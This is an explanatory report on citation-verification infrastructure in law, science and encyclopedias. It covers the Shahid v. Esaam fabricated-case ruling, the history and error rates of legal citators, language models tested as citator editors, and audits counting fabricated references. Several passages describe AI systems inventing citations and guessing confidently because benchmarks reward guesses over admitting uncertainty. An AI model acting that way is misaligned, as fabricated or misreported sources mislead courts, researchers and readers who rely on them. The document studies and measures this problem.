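# Verification infrastructure for law, science and encyclopedias under machine-generated text

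## How a false citation comes to support a conclusion

A citation is a reference to another document that a writer gives as grounds for a claim. Courts, sciences and encyclopedias all use citations to tie new claims to older ones. Each has built a verification infrastructure, consisting of the databases, indexes and human routines that let a reader check whether a cited source exists, says what the writer claims, and still stands. Most of this infrastructure dates from a time when inventing a convincing source took some effort. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write fake citations, quotations and entire papers that look genuine, and people file and publish them, sometimes without knowing they are fake.

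### What a citation does, and who opens the source

Judges in common-law countries such as the United States should decide like cases alike, so lawyers argue largely by citing earlier decisions in their briefs. Alsbrook, in *Strong Democracies Need Reliable Citations*, treats citations as the language in which judges give their reasons. On this account, a reliable citation names a source that exists, that a reader can find, and that accurately reflects the point it is cited for. In a scientific paper, a citation mostly stands in for work the authors did not repeat, such as a method or an earlier measurement. An encyclopedia depends even more on its sources, because its writers should add no findings of their own. Piccardi (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, describes Wikipedia as a gateway to secondary sources.

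Wikipedia readers rarely open the sources an article cites. Piccardi logged readers' interactions with reference links on English Wikipedia for a month and found about one click for every 300 page views (0.56% of views on desktop, 0.13% on mobile). Clicks were more common on short pages and lower-quality pages, which suggests that readers open a source when the article hasn't answered their question, rather than to check the article.

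Lawyers have a professional duty to check their citations, but checking takes time and often a paid subscription. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes attorneys who told courts they lacked the time to check AI-generated citations carefully. When the filer skips the check, the work passes to opposing counsel, law clerks and judges. People who represent themselves have more trouble checking, since many lack access to commercial databases and do not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

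When most readers see something in the form of a citation, they assume that someone before them checked the source. For a long time this was reasonable, because made-up citations were rare before language models. Liu and colleagues note that a federal court discussed one in 2009, and they now count over 1,000 court filings that contain them.

### Why a language model can cite nothing

A language model easily learns the format of a legal citation because the same elements (two party names, a volume, a page and a year) recur constantly in its training text. But no rule connects the parties to a particular volume and page, so a model that hasn't learned the pairing can't work it out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on errors for arbitrary facts of this kind. After the first stage of training, a model should err on at least roughly the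 share of them that appeared exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof relates generating text to the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones, and shows that, up to small corrections, a model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate on that task. Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so tuning a model to score well on them encourages it to guess.

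The guessed citations often contain real parts. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique, and got a citation to a 2010 article in a real journal. The article does not exist, but two of its listed authors had the surnames of real co-authors, and its title began like that of a real 2005 paper. Such a chimeric reference, a fabricated citation assembled from parts of real publications, is more likely to get past a casual reader than a wholly invented one, because a reader who half-remembers any of the parts will feel reassured.

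Niimi then had the model recommend 100 computer-science papers and looked each one up. Nineteen did not exist. Among the rest, the details were more accurate for more frequently cited papers, and above about 1,000 citations the model reproduced them almost word for word. This was a small test of a model that is now old, and the prompt demanded five papers each time without allowing comments, so the 19% rate is a poor guide to current systems. The more useful finding is that errors are concentrated among obscure sources, which readers are least able to recognise as wrong.

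Connecting a model to a search engine does not reliably prevent false citations. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten search-connected systems cited. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses did not lead to a page and had no snapshot in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, so they had probably never existed.

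The larger problem is links that open but don't support the claim they are cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports with citations. For the leading commercial models of early 2026, more than 94% of links opened and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. The language model used as a judge marked uncertain cases as failures, so it probably rejected some claims that the pages did support. When the researchers allowed longer searches by raising the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from 2 to 150, its share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. In law, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in research products with built-in retrieval.

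In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation. The systems they studied divide the work among several models, called agents: one searches, another takes notes, and another writes the report. Facts and their citations can be distorted each time one agent passes them to the next. Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sentences the researchers sampled, while an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made them in 62%. Many of these mistakes were lost or incomplete citations rather than false statements, but they also make it hard for a reader to check the claim against its source.

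### Five ways a citation fails, and a sixth

American lawyers locate a case by its reporter, the series of volumes that prints it. For example, "285 Ga. 408" means page 408 of volume 285 of the Georgia Reports. They can add a pincite, the exact page of the relevant passage. Liu and colleagues identified five kinds of failure from real filings. The wrong-page example below comes from LePhantomCite, the test set they built by planting errors in genuine briefs, and the other examples come from filings.

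| Failure | Example | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent source | A plaintiff cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)"; there is no such case | Existence check |
| Name and citation do not match | An attorney cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* under a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Existence check |
| Wrong page | The brief gives page 511 for a passage on page 514 | Support check |
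| Altered quotation | A filing put a sentence about courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct in quotation marks; the cited case, *Chambers v. NASCO*, does not contain it | Support check |
| Misrepresented content | An attorney cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about identifying the exact defamatory words; the opinion does not address the matter | Support check |

An existence check means looking the citation up in one or more registers, the databases that people treat as the record of which sources exist. A support check means reading the source to see whether it contains the quotation or backs the claim, which takes much more work. The blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that a database lookup is enough to expose a nonexistent case or a mismatched name, but finding a wrong page, an altered quotation or a misrepresented holding requires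 the text of the opinion.

A careless lookup can also miss a mismatch between the case name and number, because someone who enters the number and sees a case come up may not check that the name agrees. Checks of whether the case supports the claim can fail on the page number. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that models accept citations to the right case but the wrong page. A single citation can also fall into more than one category, for example by having both a wrong name and a bad quotation.

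Scientific references go wrong in much the same way. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that do not exist from references that get details of real papers wrong, such as the authors or year. These errors can also occur without a machine. Liu and colleagues ran their checking software on briefs from before 2022 and found a case cited to volume 216 of the Federal Reporter instead of volume 276, which looks like an ordinary typing error.

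A citation can also pass both checks and still mislead, because a higher court has since overruled the decision or a journal has since retracted the paper. A status check looks for the later document that did this, which neither the register entry nor the source's own text necessarily mentions. A source may also lose only part of its authority. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) cited a 1991 Georgia decision on attorney fees and noted in a footnote that a 1994 decision had overruled it "on other grounds", meaning on a point that did not matter here, so the 1991 decision could still be cited on fees.

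### Shahid v. Esaam

That opinion, which Judge Watkins wrote for the Georgia Court of Appeals, is also the clearest record of a fabricated citation reaching a court's decision. The husband filed for divorce in April 2022 and served his wife by publication, which means by a printed notice instead of papers delivered to her. The trial court entered a final judgment in July. In October 2023 the wife asked it to reopen the case, saying that she had moved to Texas after the separation and that her husband had not made a reasonable effort to find her.

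The husband's written response cited seven cases, and the Court of Appeals later concluded that none of them appears to exist. His attorney had the first and easiest chance to stop the error, by looking up the seven cases before filing. The wife's side could have done the same on receiving the response, though the opinion mentions no objection from her at that stage.

The trial court then denied the wife's petition in an order that cited two of the seven, *Epps* and *Hodge*. The husband's attorney purportedly drafted the order. The winning side commonly drafts an order for the judge to sign, so the signature was the last point at which a check could have kept the fabrications out of the ruling. The judge or a clerk would have caught them by looking up the two cases. Above the Law's *Trial Court Decides Case Based On AI-Hallucinated Caselaw* described the court's reliance on fake cases as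 new and alarming, since opposing counsel and judges had previously caught them before they did real harm.

The wife, or someone acting for her, did run the check, and she told the Court of Appeals that both cases were fictitious. The husband did not address this in his brief, which contained 15 citations, 11 of them bad. Seven were to cases that do not exist. An existence check would have caught those, provided the checker compared names, because the volume and page given for *Miller v. Miller* lead to a criminal appeal, *Miller v. State*. The other four cases were real but irrelevant. For example, the brief described *Blasingame v. Blasingame*, a real divorce appeal, as upholding service by publication, but the case has nothing to do with that subject. Any register would have confirmed that *Blasingame* exists, so a checker would have had to read the case to find the error.

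The husband's one serious argument was that the wife had supplied no transcript of the hearing. Without one, a Georgia appeals court ordinarily presumes that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that the wife had rebutted this presumption by pointing out that neither case cited in the order exists. On 30 June 2025 the court vacated the order and sent the case back for a new hearing. It also fined the husband's attorney $2,500, the most its rules allow. The court made no finding on who or what had put the fake cases into the order, and could only speculate that AI had written the brief.

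A source is load-bearing when removing it would change the conclusion of a later ruling, paper or article, or leave that conclusion without support. *Epps* and *Hodge* were load-bearing. Without these two invented cases, the appeals judges had no way to review the ruling meaningfully. *Johnson v. Johnson*, which the husband's brief cited in asking for attorney fees, was also invented, but the court refused the fees, and no conclusion depended on that case.

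The court did not decide that the husband had been wrong about service. He may have searched diligently, and he may win the new hearing. A conclusion that depends on a fabricated citation may still be true, but the citation gives no reason to believe it.

False citations can also affect cases with higher stakes than a divorce. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that on 22 October 2026 a federal appeals court vacated an injunction against a Mississippi law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges, and reassigned the case. The trial judge's own orders had cited invented parties, invented quotations and a nonexistent case. In Georgia, WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026) describes a new Cherokee County rule that requires filers to disclose their use of AI. A disclosure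 gives the judge a reason to check the cited cases, but does not verify them.

### What "self-correcting" would have to mean

People often call science, the common law and Wikipedia self-correcting. Taken literally, this is a testable claim about mechanisms. An error is corrected only if someone detects it, someone records the finding where others will see it, and someone tells the people who relied on the error. If any of these steps fails, the error stays in use, even if many people would have objected had they known.

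In *Shahid*, conditions favoured detecting the fabrication, recording it and notifying those who had relied on it. The person best placed to detect the fabrication was the one it had harmed, so she had good reason to look. The Court of Appeals recorded the finding in an opinion whose appendix lists fake cases by name. Notifying those who had relied on the order was easy because it concerned two people, both already before the court. A researcher whose paper builds on a fabricated or retracted source is not a party to any such proceeding and may never learn of the problem.

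Even so, the correction depended on the wife applying to appeal and the court agreeing to hear her, since she had no automatic right to this appeal. If she had not applied, the order would have stayed in force with *Epps* and *Hodge* in it. She won only a new hearing on her petition, twenty months after she filed it.

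## How a legal citator works and how often it errs

Most corrections in law, unlike the one in *Shahid*, have to reach people outside the case. When a court overrules a decision, lawyers in other towns may be citing it in briefs that same week. American lawyers check for this with a citator, an index that lists the later documents citing each legal authority and how they treated it. Lawyers and publishers have worked on citators for two centuries, and even the best ones still make many mistakes.

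### An index that runs forwards

A decision by a state's highest court binds the state's lower courts until that court overrules it or a higher authority displaces it. Nobody then amends the volume that contains the old decision. *Mastering the Lawless Science of Our Law* (Ogden, 1993) recounts the reason Samuel Linn gave in the preface to an 1857 index of Pennsylvania cases: "no case can refer to future cases which then have no existence." A reader can follow an opinion's citations back to its sources, but to find the later cases that cite it, someone has to read all the later opinions and index their citations by the case cited.

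Simon Greenleaf was the first American to publish such an index, after an embarrassment in court. Early in the nineteenth century, when he was the only lawyer in Gray, Maine, he rested an argument on an English decision, and the court told him that a later case had overruled it. In 1821 he published a list of some 600 cases that later courts had overruled, doubted or limited, with blank pages bound in so that owners could add more. By 1840 the list had grown to 3,000. Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who sent Greenleaf his own notes, had warned him that courts did not always overrule a case outright. They might attack it on a single point, or mix their doubts into a long discussion where they were hard to pick out. Reviewers complained that Greenleaf did not consistently record which point of a case later courts had rejected, and citators still have this problem.

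The reports soon became too numerous for one person to read. The United States had eighteen volumes of them in 1810 and more than 8,000 a century later. In 1895 a bar committee cited a calculation that a lawyer would have to read 200 pages a day, 300 days a year, to keep up.

Frank Shepard, a Chicago law-book salesman with no legal training, published his first citator, for Illinois, in 1875 (the company's own date is 1873). He printed it on gummed paper so that an office boy could cut out the entry for each case and paste it in the margin of the report beside it. The entry listed only the volume and page numbers of later cases that cited the decision. It did not show whether they had followed or overruled it, so the lawyer had to look up every one to find out.

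Shepard's rivals had better designs. Linn had quoted what the later court wrote, and Robert Desty's *Federal Citations* of 1878 used thirteen letter codes for the effect of one case on another. Ogden attributes Shepard's success to his plan to cover every state in one format and to his steady supplements, while most of his competitors published a single volume and moved on. Reviewers noted only around 1903, after Shepard's death, that the company had added letters for treatment, meaning what a later document does to an earlier one. A court might overrule a case, follow it, or distinguish it by holding that its rule does not apply to the present facts. The same revision, Shepard's first real answer to the complaint about Greenleaf's list, added small figures to show which numbered paragraph of a case's summary the later court had addressed.

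Online citators arrived in the mid-1970s. Westlaw added Shepard's to its research service in 1980 and, according to LexisNexis, introduced a competitor, KeyCite, in the 1990s. LexisNexis then bought Shepard's, and the State Bar of Michigan dates the rebuilt online version to 1999. Bloomberg Law has a third citator, BCite. For a while, computers did little to speed up citator updates. Ogden found that an opinion could be online within days, while its effect on older cases took months to appear in Shepard's.

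### From a new opinion to a coloured flag

Courts across the United States issue thousands of decisions a day, according to *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025). Gao works for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that is building an open citator and runs CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Her account of the prototype describes the stages any citator has to go through.

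Once it has the new opinions, the system must find every citation in them. This is hard because a judge who writes "Miranda v. Arizona, 384 U. S. 436" on one page may write "in Miranda" on the next and "id., at 508" after that. The Free Law Project uses its own program, Eyecite, to find all these forms. The system then links each citation to the right earlier case. The volume and page identify that case more reliably than the name does, since many cases have similar names.

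The citator must then determine what the later court did to the earlier case. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) describes teams of legal editors at the commercial services Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite who read how each opinion treats the cases it cites. In Gao's prototype, a language model does this using the citation, the six sentences before and after it, and a note of whether the passage comes from the court's main opinion, a concurrence or a dissent. The note matters because a dissenting judge who calls an old case wrong has not overruled it. Citators also separate treatment by other cases from direct history, meaning what happened to the same lawsuit on appeal, such as a reversal.

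Finally, the service reduces the labels to a simple signal, usually a coloured flag next to the case name, with red for the most serious negative treatment. Subscribers can also ask for an alert when a case's status changes.

### Overruled on one point

An imaginary example shows what this last step loses. Suppose that in 1985 a state's supreme court decides *Alder v. Birch*, an eviction dispute, and lays down two rules. A tenant has thirty days to contest an eviction, and a landlord may serve the papers by pinning them to the door. In 2012 the same court, in *Cedar v. Dunn*, overrules *Alder* on pinning papers to the door and does not mention the thirty days.

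The citator adds *Cedar*, finds its citation to *Alder* and links the two cases. An editor correctly enters "overruled in part", and *Alder* gets a red flag. A lawyer who wants to cite *Alder* for the thirty-day rule sees the same flag as one who wants to cite it for service on the door. If the first lawyer relies on the flag alone, she drops an authority that is still good for that rule. Citing such a case safely, as the Georgia court did in *Shahid*, requires opening the later case and comparing the point overruled with the point at issue.

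The absence of a flag can mislead too, and with worse results. Suppose a lower court depended on *Alder* in 1994 to uphold another eviction, in *Elm v. Frost*, where the landlord had pinned the papers to the door. *Cedar* never cites *Elm*, so the citator has no link between them and leaves *Elm* unflagged, even though the rule it depended on is no longer good law.

Editorial policy can leave a similar gap. Linn marked a case as overruled only if the court had used that word, since he thought it riskier to guess. Shepard's adopted a similar policy, and Ogden notes that as late as 1993 its volumes did not list *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation, as overruled.

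Some newer products start from the passage instead of the case. In September 2026 Legal Tech Monitor described a citator from Filevine, a legal software company, in which the lawyer highlights the sentences she means to rely on. The program follows the citations and also searches for later opinions with similar reasoning, including ones that never cite the case. In principle that would catch *Elm*. But Filevine's product manager confirmed that a lawyer who checks one passage of a long opinion will not necessarily learn that a higher court reversed the decision on another point.

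### Invented cases as a by-product

The makers of citators designed them to track how later decisions treat a case, not to detect fabricated citations, and assumed that the cases were real. Even so, a citator would very probably have exposed *Epps* and *Hodge*.

Citators can expose an invented case because American court decisions are published in a closed, numbered set. Free Law Project (2026) calls the volumes and page numbers of the printed reporters the canonical record of American case law, for now. Each volume has a fixed number of pages, and each case starts on a known page. A lawyer who looks up a citation to see how later courts treated the case will find nothing if no case begins on the cited page.

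Printed citators were never very good for checking whether a case existed. A citation index lists only documents that later documents have cited, so a genuine case could be missing from the printed tables because nothing had cited it. Shepard's columns also gave numbers without names, so they could not have revealed a mismatch like the one behind *Miller v. Miller* in the *Shahid* brief. The closest thing to a purpose-built check was Auto-Cite, which the publisher Lawyers Co-op developed in the late 1960s so that its editors could verify case references against records going back to the 1880s. It became the first online citator when LEXIS offered it to subscribers in about 1975.

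The set of decisions is also less closed than it used to be. Many decisions never appear in a printed reporter and carry only a number from a commercial database. When Demir and Canbaz looked for the full text of 329 citing cases in CourtListener, they could retrieve 239. Some of the rest were not yet in the collection, and others had only LexisNexis numbers, which a public database has trouble resolving. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), the Free Law Project advises using CourtListener's citation lookup to catch fake cases and a citator to catch real cases that are no longer good law.

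### How often the commercial services err

In 2018 Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, published what he believes is the largest statistical comparison of citators. He examined 357 pairs of cases in which the later case cites the earlier one. For each pair, at least one of Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite had labelled the citation as negative treatment. Hellyer read the opinions himself to decide which labels were right.

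All three services labelled the treatment negative in only 53 of the 357 pairs, or 15%. Their labels matched on the kind of negative treatment in about 11%, according to a review of the study in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Legal Tech Monitor gives Hellyer's overall failure rates as 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite. These rates count pairs that a service left out, labelled neutral or positive, or labelled negative but described wrongly.

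Hellyer's sample includes only citations that at least one of the three services had labelled negative, so the rates do not mean that a third of everything in Shepard's is wrong. The sample leaves out the many routine citations, which are presumably easier to get right. It also leaves out any negative treatment that all three services missed, so the true share of misses could be higher than he found. A single expert judged the labels, and 28 of the 357 pairs were ambiguous enough that reasonable lawyers might disagree about them.

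Much of the disagreement also concerned fairly mild treatment. Demir and Canbaz later reused 239 of the pairs. "Distinguished", which leaves the earlier case standing, was an acceptable label for 132 of them. Only 30 involved a later court overruling or reversing the earlier case, or recognising that another court had done so. Ten were neutral citations that the services had wrongly flagged. Some of the omissions were also less serious because they involved unpublished decisions.

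Even so, the services made mistakes on overruled cases, where accuracy matters most. Hellyer's data included four cases that the US Supreme Court later overruled. All three services misidentified at least one citing relationship among them, and one service labeled three of the four as something other than overruled. He also found that one wrong label could lead to others. Usually the service had the citation in its index, but its editors had misread the later opinion.

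A smaller, older test supports the same conclusion. For NJLLA's *Three citators*, a New Jersey law librarian searched for the phrase "we disapprove" and collected 30 cases that a later court had rejected at least in part. Shepard's flagged 29 of them. KeyCite put a red flag on 27 because of the disapproval itself and on one more because a third case had mentioned it. BCite gave a red symbol to six and described the treatment as positive in 18. When the librarian checked again in August 2011, BCite had changed five of those 18 to negative. The test is tiny and covers one state, but it suggests that the two older services, Shepard's and KeyCite, rarely miss a rejection in plain words, though they have trouble when judges write less plainly.

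Hellyer showed his results to the three companies before publication and printed some of their criticisms with his replies. More recent comparisons come mainly from companies with a commercial interest in the results. LexisNexis reported in 2025 that Shepard's supplied substantially more analysis than KeyCite, for the fifth year running in its own study, though more analysis is not necessarily more accurate. In September 2026, Filevine's product manager looked up the negative treatment of a single mortgage case and found 28 reported opinions on Westlaw and 13 on Lexis, with an overlap of about 41%. That would fit 12 shared opinions out of 29 in all, in which case Lexis would have missed 16 that Westlaw listed and added only one. One case chosen by a competitor is weak evidence about either service in general, and Hellyer's figures, now eight years old, remain the best available.

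### Language models as editors

Reading every opinion is the expensive part of a citator, so an obvious way to save money is to have a language model assign the labels. Demir and Canbaz tested four models on their 239 pairs. They asked each model to choose among more than a dozen specific labels, such as "overruled", "criticized by" and "questioned by", and separately among five broad groups. A model scored a point if its choice matched any label that Hellyer had accepted. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad groups, with 79.1% correct, and GPT-5-mini did best on the specific labels, with 67.7%.

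These scores are less impressive than they look, because the labels are so uneven. The broad group "limited or distinguished" was correct for 156 of the 239 pairs, so a program that gave that answer every time would have scored 65%. On the specific labels, answering "distinguished" every time would have scored 55%. The results by group are more informative:

| Broad group | Pairs in the group | Share that Gemini 2.5 Flash found |
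|---|---|---|
| Limited or distinguished | 156 | 80% |
| Criticised or questioned | 49 | 55% |
| Invalidated, for example overruled or reversed | 30 | 70% |
| Conflict among courts noted | 16 | 75% |
| Neutral | 10 | 50% |

The model therefore missed nine of the 30 invalidated cases, the kind a lawyer most needs to know about. To separate serious errors like these from minor ones, Demir and Canbaz also ranked the five groups from 1 (neutral) to 5 (invalidated) and measured how many steps each answer was from the correct group. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 0.39 of a step on average, and more than half its answers were exactly right.

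Some of the wrong answers were defensible. In one pair, the later court criticised a rule and then declined to follow it, so the model's "criticised" and Hellyer's "not followed" both describe what happened. Others were misreadings. In one, a court corrected a claimant who had read *Kail v. Heckler* too broadly, and the model treated this as the court narrowing *Kail* itself.

Comparing the models' 67.7% with Hellyer's failure rates does not show that the models match Shepard's, because the researchers told each model which two cases to compare, whereas a citator must also find the citation. The paper is also inconsistent about what the models read. According to its account of the prompts, they read the paragraphs that discuss the earlier case, but according to its discussion of limitations, they read the full opinion. Working from the full opinion is much harder, since the deciding words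 are sometimes in a footnote. The models date from 2025 and have since been superseded, so their scores probably understate what a current model could do.

Gao's earlier experiment tested a simpler task, recognizing that one Supreme Court opinion overrules another. It used a sample of about 1,000 opinions, 149 of them overruled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also an old model now, was the only one to find more than 90% of the overrulings while keeping a combined score for misses and false alarms above 80%. Only Mistral Large had a precision above 80%, meaning that more than 80% of the overrulings it reported were real. These figures imply that between a fifth and a third of the overrulings Claude reported were false alarms.

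In real case law, a larger share of the flags would be wrong, because overruled cases are much rarer there than in Gao's sample. A model that finds 90% of the overrulings in the sample with 75% precision wrongly flags about 5% of the sound opinions. Given 1,000 opinions of which ten had been overruled, it would catch nine and raise about 50 false alarms. An editor would still have to check those 59 flags, but that is far faster than reading 1,000 opinions, so the model would save most of the labour.

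Tests on longer documents have found other weaknesses. *Do LLMs Truly “Understand” When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) reports that models did worse on older Supreme Court cases than on modern ones, and that in open-ended tasks they sometimes described relationships between cases that the dates make impossible. Hicks cites 2026 research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models still sometimes wrote briefs that relied on decisions a court had set aside.

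Some error will remain however good the models become, because experts disagree too. *Citator Expert Annotation Project* (Gao, 2025) describes how the Free Law Project recruited 30 librarians, practising lawyers and court clerks to label citations by hand, as a standard for grading AI citators. By September 2025 they had reviewed more than 7,600 citations in over 180 Supreme Court cases. Two experts read each case, and a third decides where they differ. The project still needed an "Ambiguous" label for citations on which the experts could not agree. It added an "Unverifiable" label for answers for which the model has no solid evidence, so that the citator can mark an answer as uncertain instead of showing a confident flag.

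### Who owns the answer

Shepard's belongs to LexisNexis and KeyCite to Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. Both come with paid research subscriptions. Judges' opinions are not copyrighted, but the publishers own the editorial work used to tell which opinions still stand. A person without a lawyer can therefore often read a case for free but have no good way to find out whether a later court overruled it.

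Several smaller companies have tried to build citators in recent years, among them vLex, Paxton, Descrybe and Midpage. Filevine, which also has a citator, gets its cases largely from CourtListener and licenses other material to fill in missing reporter citations and page numbers. Its chief executive says the citator performs at least as well as the established ones, but there is no independent test of these products on the scale of Hellyer's.

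A copyright case will help decide how much newcomers may learn from the established publishers. Ross Intelligence, a now-defunct startup, wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each with a question and several passages graded by how well they answered it. The writers took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries its editors write for each point of law in an opinion. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued Ross in 2020. The trial judge compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the underlying opinions, and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of the headnotes had been copied.

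On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld that ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). The court held that the headnotes are original enough for copyright. It also held that the copying was not fair use because Ross used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and meant to compete with Westlaw directly. Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence.

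Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection has some force for headnotes, because Westlaw instructs its editors to keep them short and generally follow the court's language, and a rule of law can be stated accurately in only so many ways. But the 2,243 headnotes were those where the memo closely matched the headnote and hardly matched the opinion, which suggests that the editors had chosen their own words.

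Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had asked the wrong question "at every turn" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Ross now plans to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, which would be the Court's first to decide whether training AI on copyrighted material is fair use.

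The ruling concerns headnotes, not treatment labels, but it still affects citators because headnotes are the traditional way to record which point of a case a later court addressed. A Shepard's executive told Ogden in 1992 that its editors could not finish work on a new opinion until West, the publisher behind Westlaw, had supplied the headnotes, usually about three months after the decision. A newcomer that wants to show that *Alder* is no longer good law on service but still is on the thirty days must now license someone's headnotes, write its own, or work from the text of the opinions.

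The Free Law Project has taken the last of these routes, labeling treatment directly from the opinions. It intends to publish both the citator and the experts' benchmark for anyone to use. The citator was still unfinished in November 2026. In the meantime, Hicks refers readers to a commercial service to identify real cases that a court has overturned or set aside.

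## Measuring how many fabrications get through

*Shahid* is a single case, so it can't show how often a fabricated citation gets past everyone who could have caught it. That frequency matters to anyone deciding how much checking to pay for. If one citation in fifty is fake, a clerk who looks them all up will soon find some. If it is one in twenty thousand, she will spend weeks looking up genuine sources, and most of the citations her software flags as fabricated will be genuine ones, or false positives. The share of examined citations that are fabricated is the base rate. In May 2026 two large audits estimated it for biomedical papers, and their estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

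### Two ways to count

The obvious method is to judge references one at a time. Researchers run a program that flags every reference it can't match to a known publication, then investigate each flagged reference to determine whether the source exists. This produces a list of specific fakes that anyone can look up, but it tends to undercount them because the researchers drop the references they can't settle and never see the fakes the program failed to flag.

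The other method is to count all the references that match nothing and subtract the number that would have matched nothing even without fabrication. Suppose the papers in an archive contained 100,000 references in 2021, and a matching program found no record for 1,000 of them, or 1%. Chatbots were not yet in use, so nearly all of these must be genuine sources that the databases lack, or titles that the program misread. In 2025 the papers contain 200,000 references and the program fails on 2,600. At the old rate it would have failed on 2,000, so an estimated 600 references are fabricated, or 0.3% of the total.

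The estimate can't show which 600 of the 2,600 references are fake. A team that checked all 2,600 individually might prove that 350 are fake and be unable to decide on a few hundred more. The estimate also depends heavily on the old failure rate staying the same. If that rate had risen from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps because authors now cite more obscure reports, the program would have failed on 2,200 genuine references and the estimate would fall from 600 to 400.

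### An estimate for four collections of papers

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the subtraction method to 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Three of their four collections hold preprints, papers that authors post online without waiting for a journal: arXiv (mostly mathematics, physics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, of which they randomly sampled 10%.

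They searched for the title of each reference in two large databases of scholarly work and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that did not look like academic references, such as web pages, and a second attempt at extracting the titles brought the unmatched share down to 1.54%. Finally they looked up the remainder in Google Scholar. What still matched nothing was their pool of unmatched references. In all four collections its share was fairly steady until late 2022, then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. These are their estimates of the excess for August 2025:

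| Collection | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the monthly total despite its low rate, because it is much larger than the other three collections. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have taken in 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

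Zhao and colleagues think the true number is higher. They tested only titles, so a reference that attaches invented authors to a real title counts as genuine. They also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so a fake that had already spread between reference lists would pass.

The estimate could also be too high. Papers from 2025 cite newer work than papers from 2021, and if the databases had not caught up with it, some of the excess would be genuine citations. Gaps in a register can greatly inflate the measured rate. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), the measured share of fabricated citations in a set of legal texts fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1% when the same texts were compared with a version of the register rebuilt ten weeks later. Zhao and colleagues used several large databases, so they are less exposed to this problem, but at a rate of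 0.27%, even small gaps could distort the result.

The researchers also estimated how many fabricated references get past arXiv's moderators, who screen submissions. They obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references passed moderation. The moderators do not audit reference lists, and they accept far more manuscripts than they reject, so most fabricated references are in papers that otherwise look acceptable.

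Journals removed few of the fabricated references in the papers they published. The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. This sample includes only preprints that a journal went on to publish, so it misses papers that editors rejected because of their references. *Nature* reported in April 2026 that an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy* had rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in January over fake references. Journals may therefore stop a larger share of fabricated references than the 14.7% removed from the papers in this sample.

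### Counting fakes one by one in medicine

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to the medical journal *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) judged references individually. They started with the open-access part of PubMed Central from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, which held nearly 2.5 million papers and 125.6 million references. They kept the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each article it indexes.

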